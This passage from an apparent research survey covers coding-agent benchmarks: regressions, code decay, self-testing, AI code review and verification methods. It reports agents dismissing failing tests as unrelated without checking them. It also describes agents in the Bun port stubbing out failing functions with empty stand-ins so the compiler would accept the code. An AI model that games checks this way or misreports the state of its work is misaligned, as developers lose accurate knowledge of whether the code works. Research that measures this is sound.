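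Recordings of the runs point to the same cause. Three language models reviewed them to find the reason for each failure, and traced 72.9% of failures in later stages to a defect left over from an earlier stage. The defect explained 47.1% of the failures completely and 25.9% partly. One of the researchers labelled 90 failures without seeing the models' answers, and the labels matched every time. Of 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature. Agents seldom noticed the earlier failure.

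Losing older text from the context mattered much less than building on a failed stage. In later stages of similar length, agents did 5 or 6 points worse if the harness had compacted the conversation. The gap between stages that followed a pass and stages that followed a failure was 47.6 points. Success also didn't decline in later stages as long as every earlier stage had passed. These are correlations, but they make it unlikely that forgetting is the main reason features fail.

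A developer who tests only the latest change would miss many of these failures. Of 273 runs that passed the last stage's tests, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature.

### Why the regression rates look so different

Between 23% and 43% of BOBA-Bench attempts, depending on the model, broke a working test at some point. Wang and colleagues found much lower rates in FeatureArc, 7.3% and 3.3%.

Much of this is due to the length of the chains. About 2.5% of BOBA-Bench's requests broke an older test. If those breaks were independent, the chance of at least one break in 20 requests would be 1 − 0.975^20, or 40%. The average FeatureArc feature has 3.6 stages, so only 2.6 extensions could break an earlier stage. At the same rate, the chance of at least one break would be 1 − 0.975^2.6, or 6%.

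The two benchmarks also differ in which runs and breaks they count. BOBA-Bench includes every attempt and counts a break even if the agent later repairs it. FeatureArc's two figures leave out runs in which the new behaviour never worked, and they depend only on the final code. Across all FeatureArc runs, 11.1% ended with a failure in behaviour that existed before the feature, and this figure is more comparable to BOBA-Bench's.

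Most regressions in BOBA-Bench broke the agent's own fairly recent work. When a chain's first failure was one of these regressions, the most recent request it broke was typically three requests earlier, and in about a third of cases at least five earlier.

### Does the code itself decay?

Hidden tests can't detect code that works but is becoming a mess. Naur's compiler decayed in this way under programmers who lacked its theory. BOBA-Bench and FeatureArc are also limited as tests of design, because they start from projects that people designed. SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI, two other benchmarks built from project histories, start from such projects too. In SWE-Milestone, pass rates fell from 80% to 38% along chains of development steps. SWE-CI has agents maintain projects that run automatic tests on every change.

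*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts each agent with an empty folder. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and each checkpoint describes only the program's external behavior. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. If the agent scatters rules for Python throughout the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program later. As in BOBA-Bench, the agent begins each checkpoint without the earlier conversation.

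The researchers measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. Every function *f* gets a mass:

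mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and three functions with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each. The masses are 16 × 10 = 160 and 5 × 4 = 20, so

erosion = 160 / (160 + 20 + 20 + 20) = 0.73

If the agent split the large function into pieces that each had a CC of 10 or less, erosion would drop to zero, even if the agent chose the pieces badly. Erosion measures only where the complexity is, not the quality of the design.

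Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its CC had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop, which had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

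Correctness was also poor. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the tests of core behaviour alone, at 67.3%. All 15 models are older than those in BOBA-Bench, so these scores are probably out of date.

### Does untidy code make the next request harder?

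Orlanski and colleagues found almost no relationship between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint. The correlation was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If decay made chains fail, programs with high erosion should pass less often. Erosion was slightly better at predicting the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but program length predicted both better (−0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, and much of that increase may reflect longer programs.

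SlopCodeBench can't test the effect of decay directly because it never puts an agent's next task on a tidier program. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer. It used 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The study combined five coding systems with two language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

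Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when building on their own earlier changes than when building on the developers' code. On the first task, where both versions of the code are identical, the two sets of runs differed by 1.8 points, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. The disadvantage came mainly from mistakes already in the code. Two thirds of the projects that agents had changed were already failing a test from an earlier task, and on those projects agents solved the new task 7.6 points less often. On projects that passed all earlier tests and did not already have the new task done, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', but that difference could be due to chance.

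In one sequence, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed how a library splits its input into lines and failed the hidden tests. In the next task, it reused the faulty logic and failed again, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

The gap grows to 14.0 points when every earlier test must pass as well as the new ones. Much of that comes from the scoring, because agents seldom fix the failures they inherit. Every test passed by the end in 1.9% of the tasks that began with an earlier test failing.

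This agrees with BOBA-Bench's finding that verified agent code is nearly as good to build on as the developers' code. Agents' programs get messier, but in these experiments the mess rarely stopped an agent from making the next change correctly. One possible reason is that an agent can read a 240-line function in one step, while a person would find it tedious. The duplicated functions that Ma and colleagues found would also pass every test until a request required changing both copies and the agent changed only one.

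These experiments may be too short to show the damage Naur described. Pan and colleagues' sequences have three tasks, SlopCodeBench's problems have at most eight checkpoints, and BOBA-Bench stops after 20 requests. Naur's compiler, by contrast, took about ten years to become ineffective.

### Comparison with real repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The table compares their latest versions with the agents' programs. It includes a test in which GPT-5.5 was told to avoid bloated functions, needless checks and similar faults.

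| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source repositories | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All agents, ordinary instructions | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary instructions | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary instructions | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Agents' code was on average twice as eroded as the repositories' code, but GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the repositories' when it was given the extra instructions. The ordinary instructions asked only for a program that meets the specification, so part of the gap between agents and repositories may come from what the agents were asked to do. The extra instructions may also have made the code less correct. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 9.2% of checkpoints with them and 14.8% without them, although a difference of that size could be chance. The extra instructions also didn't stop the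 decay. Of the three GPT models compared in detail, only GPT-5.4 ended with tidier code than it started with.

The researchers sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history. Erosion grew about five times as much per checkpoint in the agents' programs as it did between consecutive sampled commits in the repositories. This comparison is loose, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit may alter a few lines of a mature one. A high score also doesn't always indicate neglect. Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each type of language model.

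The repositories give only weak evidence of how agents have affected real projects. Of these, 321 had enough commits to compare the periods before and after January 2024. Erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them, with a median increase of 0.014, about half of what an agent's program gained in a single checkpoint. The comparison doesn't separate agents' commits from people's, and projects can erode as they age even without AI.

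## Can an agent tell when its own code is wrong?

Agents' silent misses occur even when they test their code. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and Cuadron and Gupta found that 59% of the misses followed a clean test run. Submissions made after a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

### Why a self-test can share the mistake

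Suppose the shop's developer asks for free shipping on orders of $50 or more. The agent reads this as "more than $50" and writes a function and a test:

```python
def shipping(amount):
    return 0 if amount > 5000 else 499
def test_shipping():
    assert shipping(5000) == 499
```

An order of exactly $50 should ship free, but the function charges $4.99. The test passes because it repeats the misreading. A test can also miss the mistake by leaving out the $50 case. If the agent had tested only $40 and $60 orders, the test would have passed with either `>` or `>=`.

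More tests from the same agent may not reveal its mistakes. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that when one run produces both the code and the test, a single blind spot can affect both, as well as the decision to stop.

In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues had three language models judge whether an agent's checks covered every criterion in the specification. The code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 54.9% of stages where the checks covered every criterion, and in 42.1% where they covered only some. But in 239 stages, the code still failed the hidden tests even though the checks covered every criterion, the previous stage (if there was one) had passed, and the final self-test passed. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of these failures, and missed cases or incomplete work explained 24.3%.

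### What a passing or failing self-test is worth

In FeatureArc, the last self-test an agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. When it passed, the code also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% when it failed. The gap shrinks to 5 points when agents are compared at the same stage of the same task. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was half a point (68.6% against 68.1%).

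A passing self-test is especially misleading when the agent is building on an earlier failure. In 713 stages that followed a failure, the agent's last self-test passed, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. That is barely better than the 22.6% pass rate for all stages that followed a failure.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The rate ranged from 90.2% for Hunyuan 4 Preview to 99.0% for Grok 4.7. Language models judged this from the recordings, but a researcher who independently labelled 60 stages agreed with them on 56. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Agents therefore seem to have more trouble noticing errors than repairing them, although the errors they noticed may have been easier to fix.

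Agents often dismiss a failing self-test without checking whether their own changes caused it. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. It had checked that claim in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage. Many of the unchecked claims may be true, since nearly half of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

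Even this check can mislead an agent working on its own code, because a failure present at the start of the stage may come from the agent's earlier work. An agent can also get a correct result and still choose the wrong fix. In the lkml case from BOBA-Bench, Claude Fable 5 ran the check and correctly found that the two failures were older than its edit, but it still put the colon back.

Sometimes the agent has already seen evidence of its mistake. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 silent misses by five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. In at least 43 of them, a test that later failed in the hidden grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared.

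### Tests from a separate agent

If the trouble is that one agent writes both the code and the test, a second agent could write the test. Tao and colleagues built a system that does this for bug fixes:

1. A test agent reads the bug report and the original code, but not the fix, and writes a test.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code and accepts it only if it fails there, as a test for an unfixed bug should.
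3. A repair agent writes a fix. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the fix up to five times, but it can't change the test.

In one case, Django was supposed to raise an error whenever a certain argument had the wrong type. The repair agent's first fix checked the type only when the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list got through. The separate test happened to use an empty list, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

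Whether the system helps depends on the quality of the tests. Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B solved 61.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a test agent, 57.3% with tests written by a second copy of the same model, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model.

Only 22.2% of the copy's tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, as a correct test should. Training raised this share to 62.2%. The researchers also trained the repair agent, which then solved 68.3% of problems alone and 72.6% with the trained test agent. The extra 4.3 points required more computation to write tests and revise fixes.

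Stronger models also write tests that reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta asked four models to write tests from a specification alone, then ran the tests on the developers' correct solution. The solution passed 55.9% of Claude Fable 5's test suites, 42.2% of GLM-5.2's, 35.5% of Kimi K3's and 30.1% of GPT-5.6-sol's. A separate agent doesn't share the first agent's reasoning, but it can still misread the same sentence in the specification or make a new mistake.

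### Asking another model to review the code

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether models can judge finished work. For each of ten models, they collected 109 pieces of code that the model had submitted as finished but that failed a hidden test. They paired each piece with correct code the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 pieces.

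The reviewer worked in a fresh container with nothing in it to show who had written the code. It could read the repository and write and run its own tests, but it couldn't see the hidden tests. It was limited to 60 calls to the language model and 45 minutes of running commands. It then had to accept the code, reject it or abstain.

| Reviewer | Accepted wrong code | Rejected correct code | Right about both items in a pair |
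|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

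Overall, the reviewers were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted nearly everything. The GPT models rejected about half of everything, whether it was correct or not.

The reviewers' own tests didn't help much. They ran properly in at least 94% of reviews, but they failed the incorrect code and passed the correct code in at most 12.8% of pairs.

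The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code, although nothing identified which code was theirs. They also rejected less of their own correct code than of other models'. One likely reason is that a model reads a specification the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it, which is also the problem with self-tests.

The reviewers may be somewhat better than these scores suggest. Some of BOBA-Bench's hidden tests are faulty, so some of the "wrong" code may have been acceptable. Other code was wrong because it broke behaviour from an earlier request whose tests weren't in the repository.

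In everyday use, most submissions are correct, so an agent that wrongly rejects even a small share of them raises many false alarms. About 86 of every 1,000 submissions in BOBA-Bench introduced a failure. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of those 86 and 71 of the 914 correct ones. GPT-6 Astra would reject about 51 of the wrong ones and 534 of the correct ones. Fewer than one in ten of GPT-6 Astra's rejections would be justified, which is no better than picking submissions at random.

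### More favourable evidence on AI review

Other results from 2026 make AI reviewers look more useful. Sashiko, an agent that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers had let all of those bugs through. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), tools including Claude Code and Codex identified about 40% of a set of issues that human reviewers had raised.

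*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 changes to Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, criticized and revised their own reviews before finishing. They found about a third of the bugs overall, and 45.8% and 48.8% of the most severe ones.

These figures measure how many bugs a reviewer finds, not how often it objects to correct code, so they don't contradict BOBA-Bench. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code in BOBA-Bench, which would look like a good result without its results on correct code. Still, a comment that identifies a specific bug is more useful than a bare rejection, because a developer can check the line it refers to.

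Training and better access to the code may help. OpenAI trained a dedicated reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and reports that it found more bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. The reviewer now checks every proposed change at OpenAI. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive.

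But developers can't react to bugs the reviewer missed. In tests by Pereira and colleagues, 78.0% of comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial AI reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. They conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide alone which changes are merged.

### What one message from outside is worth

An agent that can't find its own mistakes may still be able to fix them once it is told they exist. In another BOBA-Bench experiment, whenever a request left one of the chain's hidden tests failing, the agent received the specification again with a message that external verification had failed. The message didn't describe the fault. The agent then had one chance to repair its work, in a new conversation, before the next request.

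On average, this raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The table compares one attempt per chain with and without the message, so its figures differ slightly from the eight-attempt averages given earlier.

| Language model | Completed, no message | Completed, with message | Broke a working test, no message | Broke a working test, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
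| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

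All ten models improved, though the three GPT models' gains are small enough to be due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed by 3 to 9 points, perhaps because the agent had to fix its code without seeing the conversation in which it was written.

The new conversation alone doesn't explain the gain, since it didn't help without the message. What matters is whether the repair succeeds. In a related experiment with five models, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. (The mistakes that agents managed to repair may also have come from easier chains.)

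The GPT models gained more when they could continue the conversation in which they had made the mistake. With the same message, GPT-6 Astra then completed 68.2% of chains instead of 52.1%, and GPT-5.6-sol completed 59.3% instead of 43.9%. This version of the experiment scored chains differently, so the gains aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

Naming the failing tests helps more than repeating that something is wrong. In continued conversations, GPT-5.6-sol repaired 30.0% of its misses after a message saying only that something was wrong, and 46.4% when the message also named the tests. Without the names, it needed about three or four rounds to do as well. In new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of misses in one round with the names, but only 28.8% after four rounds without them.

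The name of a failing test can be a strong hint. In the cleo case, where GPT-5.6-sol had broken decorators used alone, one of the failing tests was called `test_option_decorator`. But agents also change more code when they have the names. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12.0% of repair rounds when it had the names, compared with 7.2% after the bare message.

### How many false alarms can an agent tolerate?

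In these experiments the message came from the hidden tests, so it was almost always justified, but a person trying out a feature will sometimes complain about code that works. To find out how much this matters, Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random in 100 chains, while still reporting every real failure. The agents continued the same conversation throughout.

| Language model | Chains completed, no messages | No false alarms | 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | 1 in 2 rejected |
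|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |

The code still passed after about 98% of false alarms, whether or not the agent changed it, so a few false alarms did little harm. When half of the correct submissions were rejected, most of the benefit was lost, and needless repairs took up about a third of all calls to the language model.

False alarms do more harm when each repair starts in a new conversation, where the agent is told to fix working code that it doesn't remember writing. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten, 3.5% to 11.4% of the needless repairs in new conversations broke a working test, depending on the model, compared with under 2% in continued conversations. With new conversations, GPT-5.6-sol completed 41% of chains, compared with 49% when it received no messages at all, though that difference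 could be chance.

### Agents that check one another

Developers increasingly have one agent write code and another approve it. Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that an AI reviewer would recover much less than the hidden tests did, though they didn't test one as the source of the message. A reviewer like GPT-6 Astra would miss 40% of the wrong submissions and reject more than half of the correct ones, which is about the false-alarm rate that cancelled most of the benefit. A reviewer like Claude Fable 5 would rarely reject correct submissions but would approve 93% of the wrong ones.

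Adding more reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes. They may not, because different models often first fail at the same request in a chain. A reviewer adds more when it has information the author lacked, such as a test that a person has checked or the developer's answer to a question about the request. When a main agent divides work among helpers, Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the verdict directly to the helper that wrote the code, so that it doesn't stop at the main agent.

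It is unclear how well these results will hold for newer models. The latest ones in the review experiment came out in September 2026. Claude models had been improving quickly until then. Opus 4.8, released in May, was right about both items in 4.8% of pairs, Opus 5 in July in about 9.7%, and Opus 5.5 in September in about 18.8%. The GPT models' rate fell from 12.9% for GPT-5.6-sol in July to 8.3% for GPT-6.1-sol in September, although GPT-6.1-sol was slightly better at completing chains.

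## Which automatic checks show that code does what was intended?

The AI reviewers in BOBA-Bench were barely more accurate than chance at judging finished code. A compiler, test or proof checker applies a fixed rule, so a plausible explanation from the agent doesn't change the result. But it checks only what the rule covers, and someone has to choose the rule.

The function below splits a bill, in whole cents, among several people.

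```python
def split(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    return [total // people] * people
```

The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, and the multiplication repeats the share once per person. Splitting 90 cents among three people gives 30 each, which is right. Splitting 100 cents gives 33 each, or 99 in total, so one cent disappears.

### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its language. A type checker reads the code without running it and checks that each value is the kind the surrounding code requires. In `split`, the labels `int` and `list[int]` specify whole numbers. If an agent wrote `/` instead of `//`, each share of 100 cents would be 33.33…, and a type checker would report the conflict. Even in code that no test runs, both tools catch the missing names and wrong parameter types that caused many of the compilation failures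 in FeatureArc.

The type checker doesn't catch the lost cent, because 33 is a whole number. It also accepts `split(3, 100)`, which has the arguments in the wrong order, so it divides 3 cents among 100 people and charges everyone nothing. If a team defined separate types for amounts of money and numbers of people, the checker would reject the swapped arguments but still miss the lost cent.

### The tests a project already has

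Suppose the project has one test for this function:

```python
assert split(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
```

The test passes and runs every line of the function, so a coverage report would show that tests run 100% of its lines. Existing tests are good at catching regressions in the cases someone thought of, which here didn't include a bill that doesn't divide evenly.

Tests also help only if the agent runs the right ones. A full test suite can take too long to run after every edit, and the tests closest to the edited file may miss code that depends on it indirectly. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that traces names, calls and imports through a Python project to build a map from source files to tests. The agent gets this map and twenty lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the affected tests, run them and repair any failures.

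The researchers tried this on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small language model that they compressed to run on consumer hardware. They also tested an agent that was told to write tests first but had no map.

| | Default instructions | Tests first, no map | Tests first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tests that the patches broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
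| Problems solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |

In the first row, two problems in the astronomy library astropy account for 390 of the 407 failures that the map seems to have prevented. With default instructions, the agent broke all 322 tests on one problem and all 80 on the other. With the map, it broke 12 on the first and submitted no patch for the second. Likewise, three Django problems account for 603 of the 799 failures under the instructions to write tests first. The map may help prevent the rare patches that break many tests, but about a third of patches still broke something.

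Alonso and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions took up scarce context and encouraged more ambitious changes. They warn that stronger language models may not react this way. In a second trial, the agent used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and solved eight of 25 problems with the map and six without it. It caused no regressions in either case.

A patch can pass every relevant test and still be unacceptable. Alonso and colleagues cite a March 2026 result from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Maintainers of three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and would have refused to merge roughly half. Regressions and code quality were among the main reasons. SWE-bench also runs a project's old tests, so the regressions were presumably in behaviour that the tests didn't cover. Patches rejected for code quality may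 still produce the right results, so only some of the rejected patches behave incorrectly.

### Tests from someone who hasn't seen the code

Someone who starts from the specification can notice cases that the code's author overlooked. Suppose the specification asks for the bill to be split "as evenly as possible, in whole cents". A tester would probably try an awkward amount and write this:

```python
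assert split(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]
```

The test fails and exposes the lost cent. However, the specification leaves open who pays the extra cent, so `[33, 33, 34]` is an equally good answer that this test would reject. Such ambiguities may be one reason AI-written test suites rejected so many correct solutions in BOBA-Bench.

### Properties instead of examples

A property is a statement that should hold for every input. A tester can often state one without knowing the exact answer. Whoever pays the extra cent, the parts have to sum to the total. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each. Here is such a test with Hypothesis, a Python library:

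```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(total=st.integers(0, 100_000), people=st.integers(1, 50))
def test_split(total, people):
    assert sum(split(total, people)) == total
```

Hypothesis tries a hundred inputs by default. After a failure, it searches for a simpler input that also fails. For the faulty `split`, it would typically end up with 1 cent split between two people, who both pay nothing.

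A function that charges the first person the whole bill would still satisfy this property, so the tester needs another one requiring that no two people's shares differ by more than a cent.

| Answer for 100 cents and three people | Parts sum to the total | Parts differ by at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | no | yes |
| 100, 0, 0 | yes | no |
| 34, 33, 33 | yes | yes |
| 33, 33, 34 | yes | yes |

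If the test also requires one part per person, only the order of the parts remains open. Suppose *k* people pay *q* + 1 cents and everyone else pays *q*, with *k* smaller than the number of people. Then

total = *q* × people + *k*

so *q* and *k* must be the quotient and remainder of the division. For 100 cents and three people, *q* is 33 and *k* is 1.

Language models can propose properties too. Anthropic built an agent that reads a function, its documentation and its existing tests, then writes property-based tests for it. Run on over 100 popular Python packages, the agent found a real bug in `numpy.random.wald`, which draws random numbers. Its proposed fix was wrong, though, and the researchers traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation. A failing property shows only that the code and the property disagree, so somebody still has to find the cause, which is sometimes a mistake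 in the property itself.

Generated inputs can also miss rare faults. If a version of `split` failed only for a bill of 77,777 cents, a hundred random bills of up to 100,000 cents would have about a 0.1% chance of including that amount.

### Comparison with an older program

When an agent rewrites a program that already works, the old version can supply the expected outputs. The developer runs both versions on the same inputs and investigates every difference. This also settles cases the specification left open. For example, if the old `split` returned `[33, 33, 34]`, the new one should too.

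Old mistakes carry over in the same way. If the old function lost a cent, a faithful copy has to lose it too, and a corrected version would fail the comparison. It also covers only the inputs that somebody tries.

In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a looser form of this check. A language model translated OpenAI's Codex agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and scores on public agent benchmarks guided the revisions. A similar score shows that the new agent solves tasks about as well as the original, but the two could still handle permissions, errors or settings quite differently.

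### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

The Bun project used a much more detailed record of old behaviour. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, and the port cost about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

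Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept recurring in Bun, such as using memory after the program has released it. The agents translated the code file by file and kept its structure. Three kinds of check followed:

- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. At one point they took the instruction to get everything to compile too literally and replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted those, since an empty function breaks no rule.
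- Two separate agents reviewed each change and looked for reasons it might be wrong. One caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.
- Bun's existing tests had to pass. They are written in TypeScript and run on Bun from outside, so they worked unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons.

Sumner also read much of the code alongside the original and confirmed that the tests were running. Nobody skipped or deleted any of them. The team merged the port once every test passed on all platforms.

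At least 19 regressions got through, all of which the team has since fixed. Sumner says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program performed an action inside an assertion, a line that checks an assumption while the program runs. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, the builds that users receive. The action disappeared along with it. Python has the same trap:

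```python
assert register(file) == expected
```

With Python's `-O` option, assertions don't run, so `register` never registers the file. In Bun, the equivalent mistake broke automatic page updates for some React projects, but developers' debug builds still worked.

In another case, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original calculated 2,048. That lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the limit. The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Tests would catch either problem only if they included a project with hundreds of thousands of file names.

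Nineteen regressions is few for a port of this size, but the count includes only those people have found. After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to around 15 proposed fixes, though some of those bugs may predate the port. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the last Zig release.

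### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the rewrite to the one engineer and the $120,000.

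InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub moved the runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, using 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). An interface called N-API let the old and new parts run together, so GitHub could keep shipping releases during the move. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes.

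In a gradual port, users try each new part while most of the old program is still in place, and a fault that appears after one step probably comes from that step. Sumner preferred to port everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and that code can contain mistakes. The steps of a gradual port can also be large. If the new code was spread evenly over the 128 pull requests, each contained more than 6,000 lines, so catching mistakes probably depended heavily on the tests.

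### Formal proof

Tests cover the inputs somebody tries, while a formal proof can cover all of them. Here is a version of `split` that hands out the leftover cents:

```python
def split(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]:
    share, extra = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (people - extra)
```

`divmod` returns the quotient and the remainder. The first `extra` people pay one cent more than the others, so the parts sum to

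extra × (share + 1) + (people − extra) × share = people × share + extra = total

The last step is the definition of division with a remainder. The argument covers every bill and every group of at least one person, including the bill of 77,777 cents that random testing would probably miss.

In formal verification, someone writes the specification and the proof in a language that a program called a proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, can check. The proof assistant accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote it. Language models suit this work because they can keep trying until the proof assistant accepts a proof, and a wrong attempt wastes only time.

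Proofs about real software used to take a huge amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work done with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

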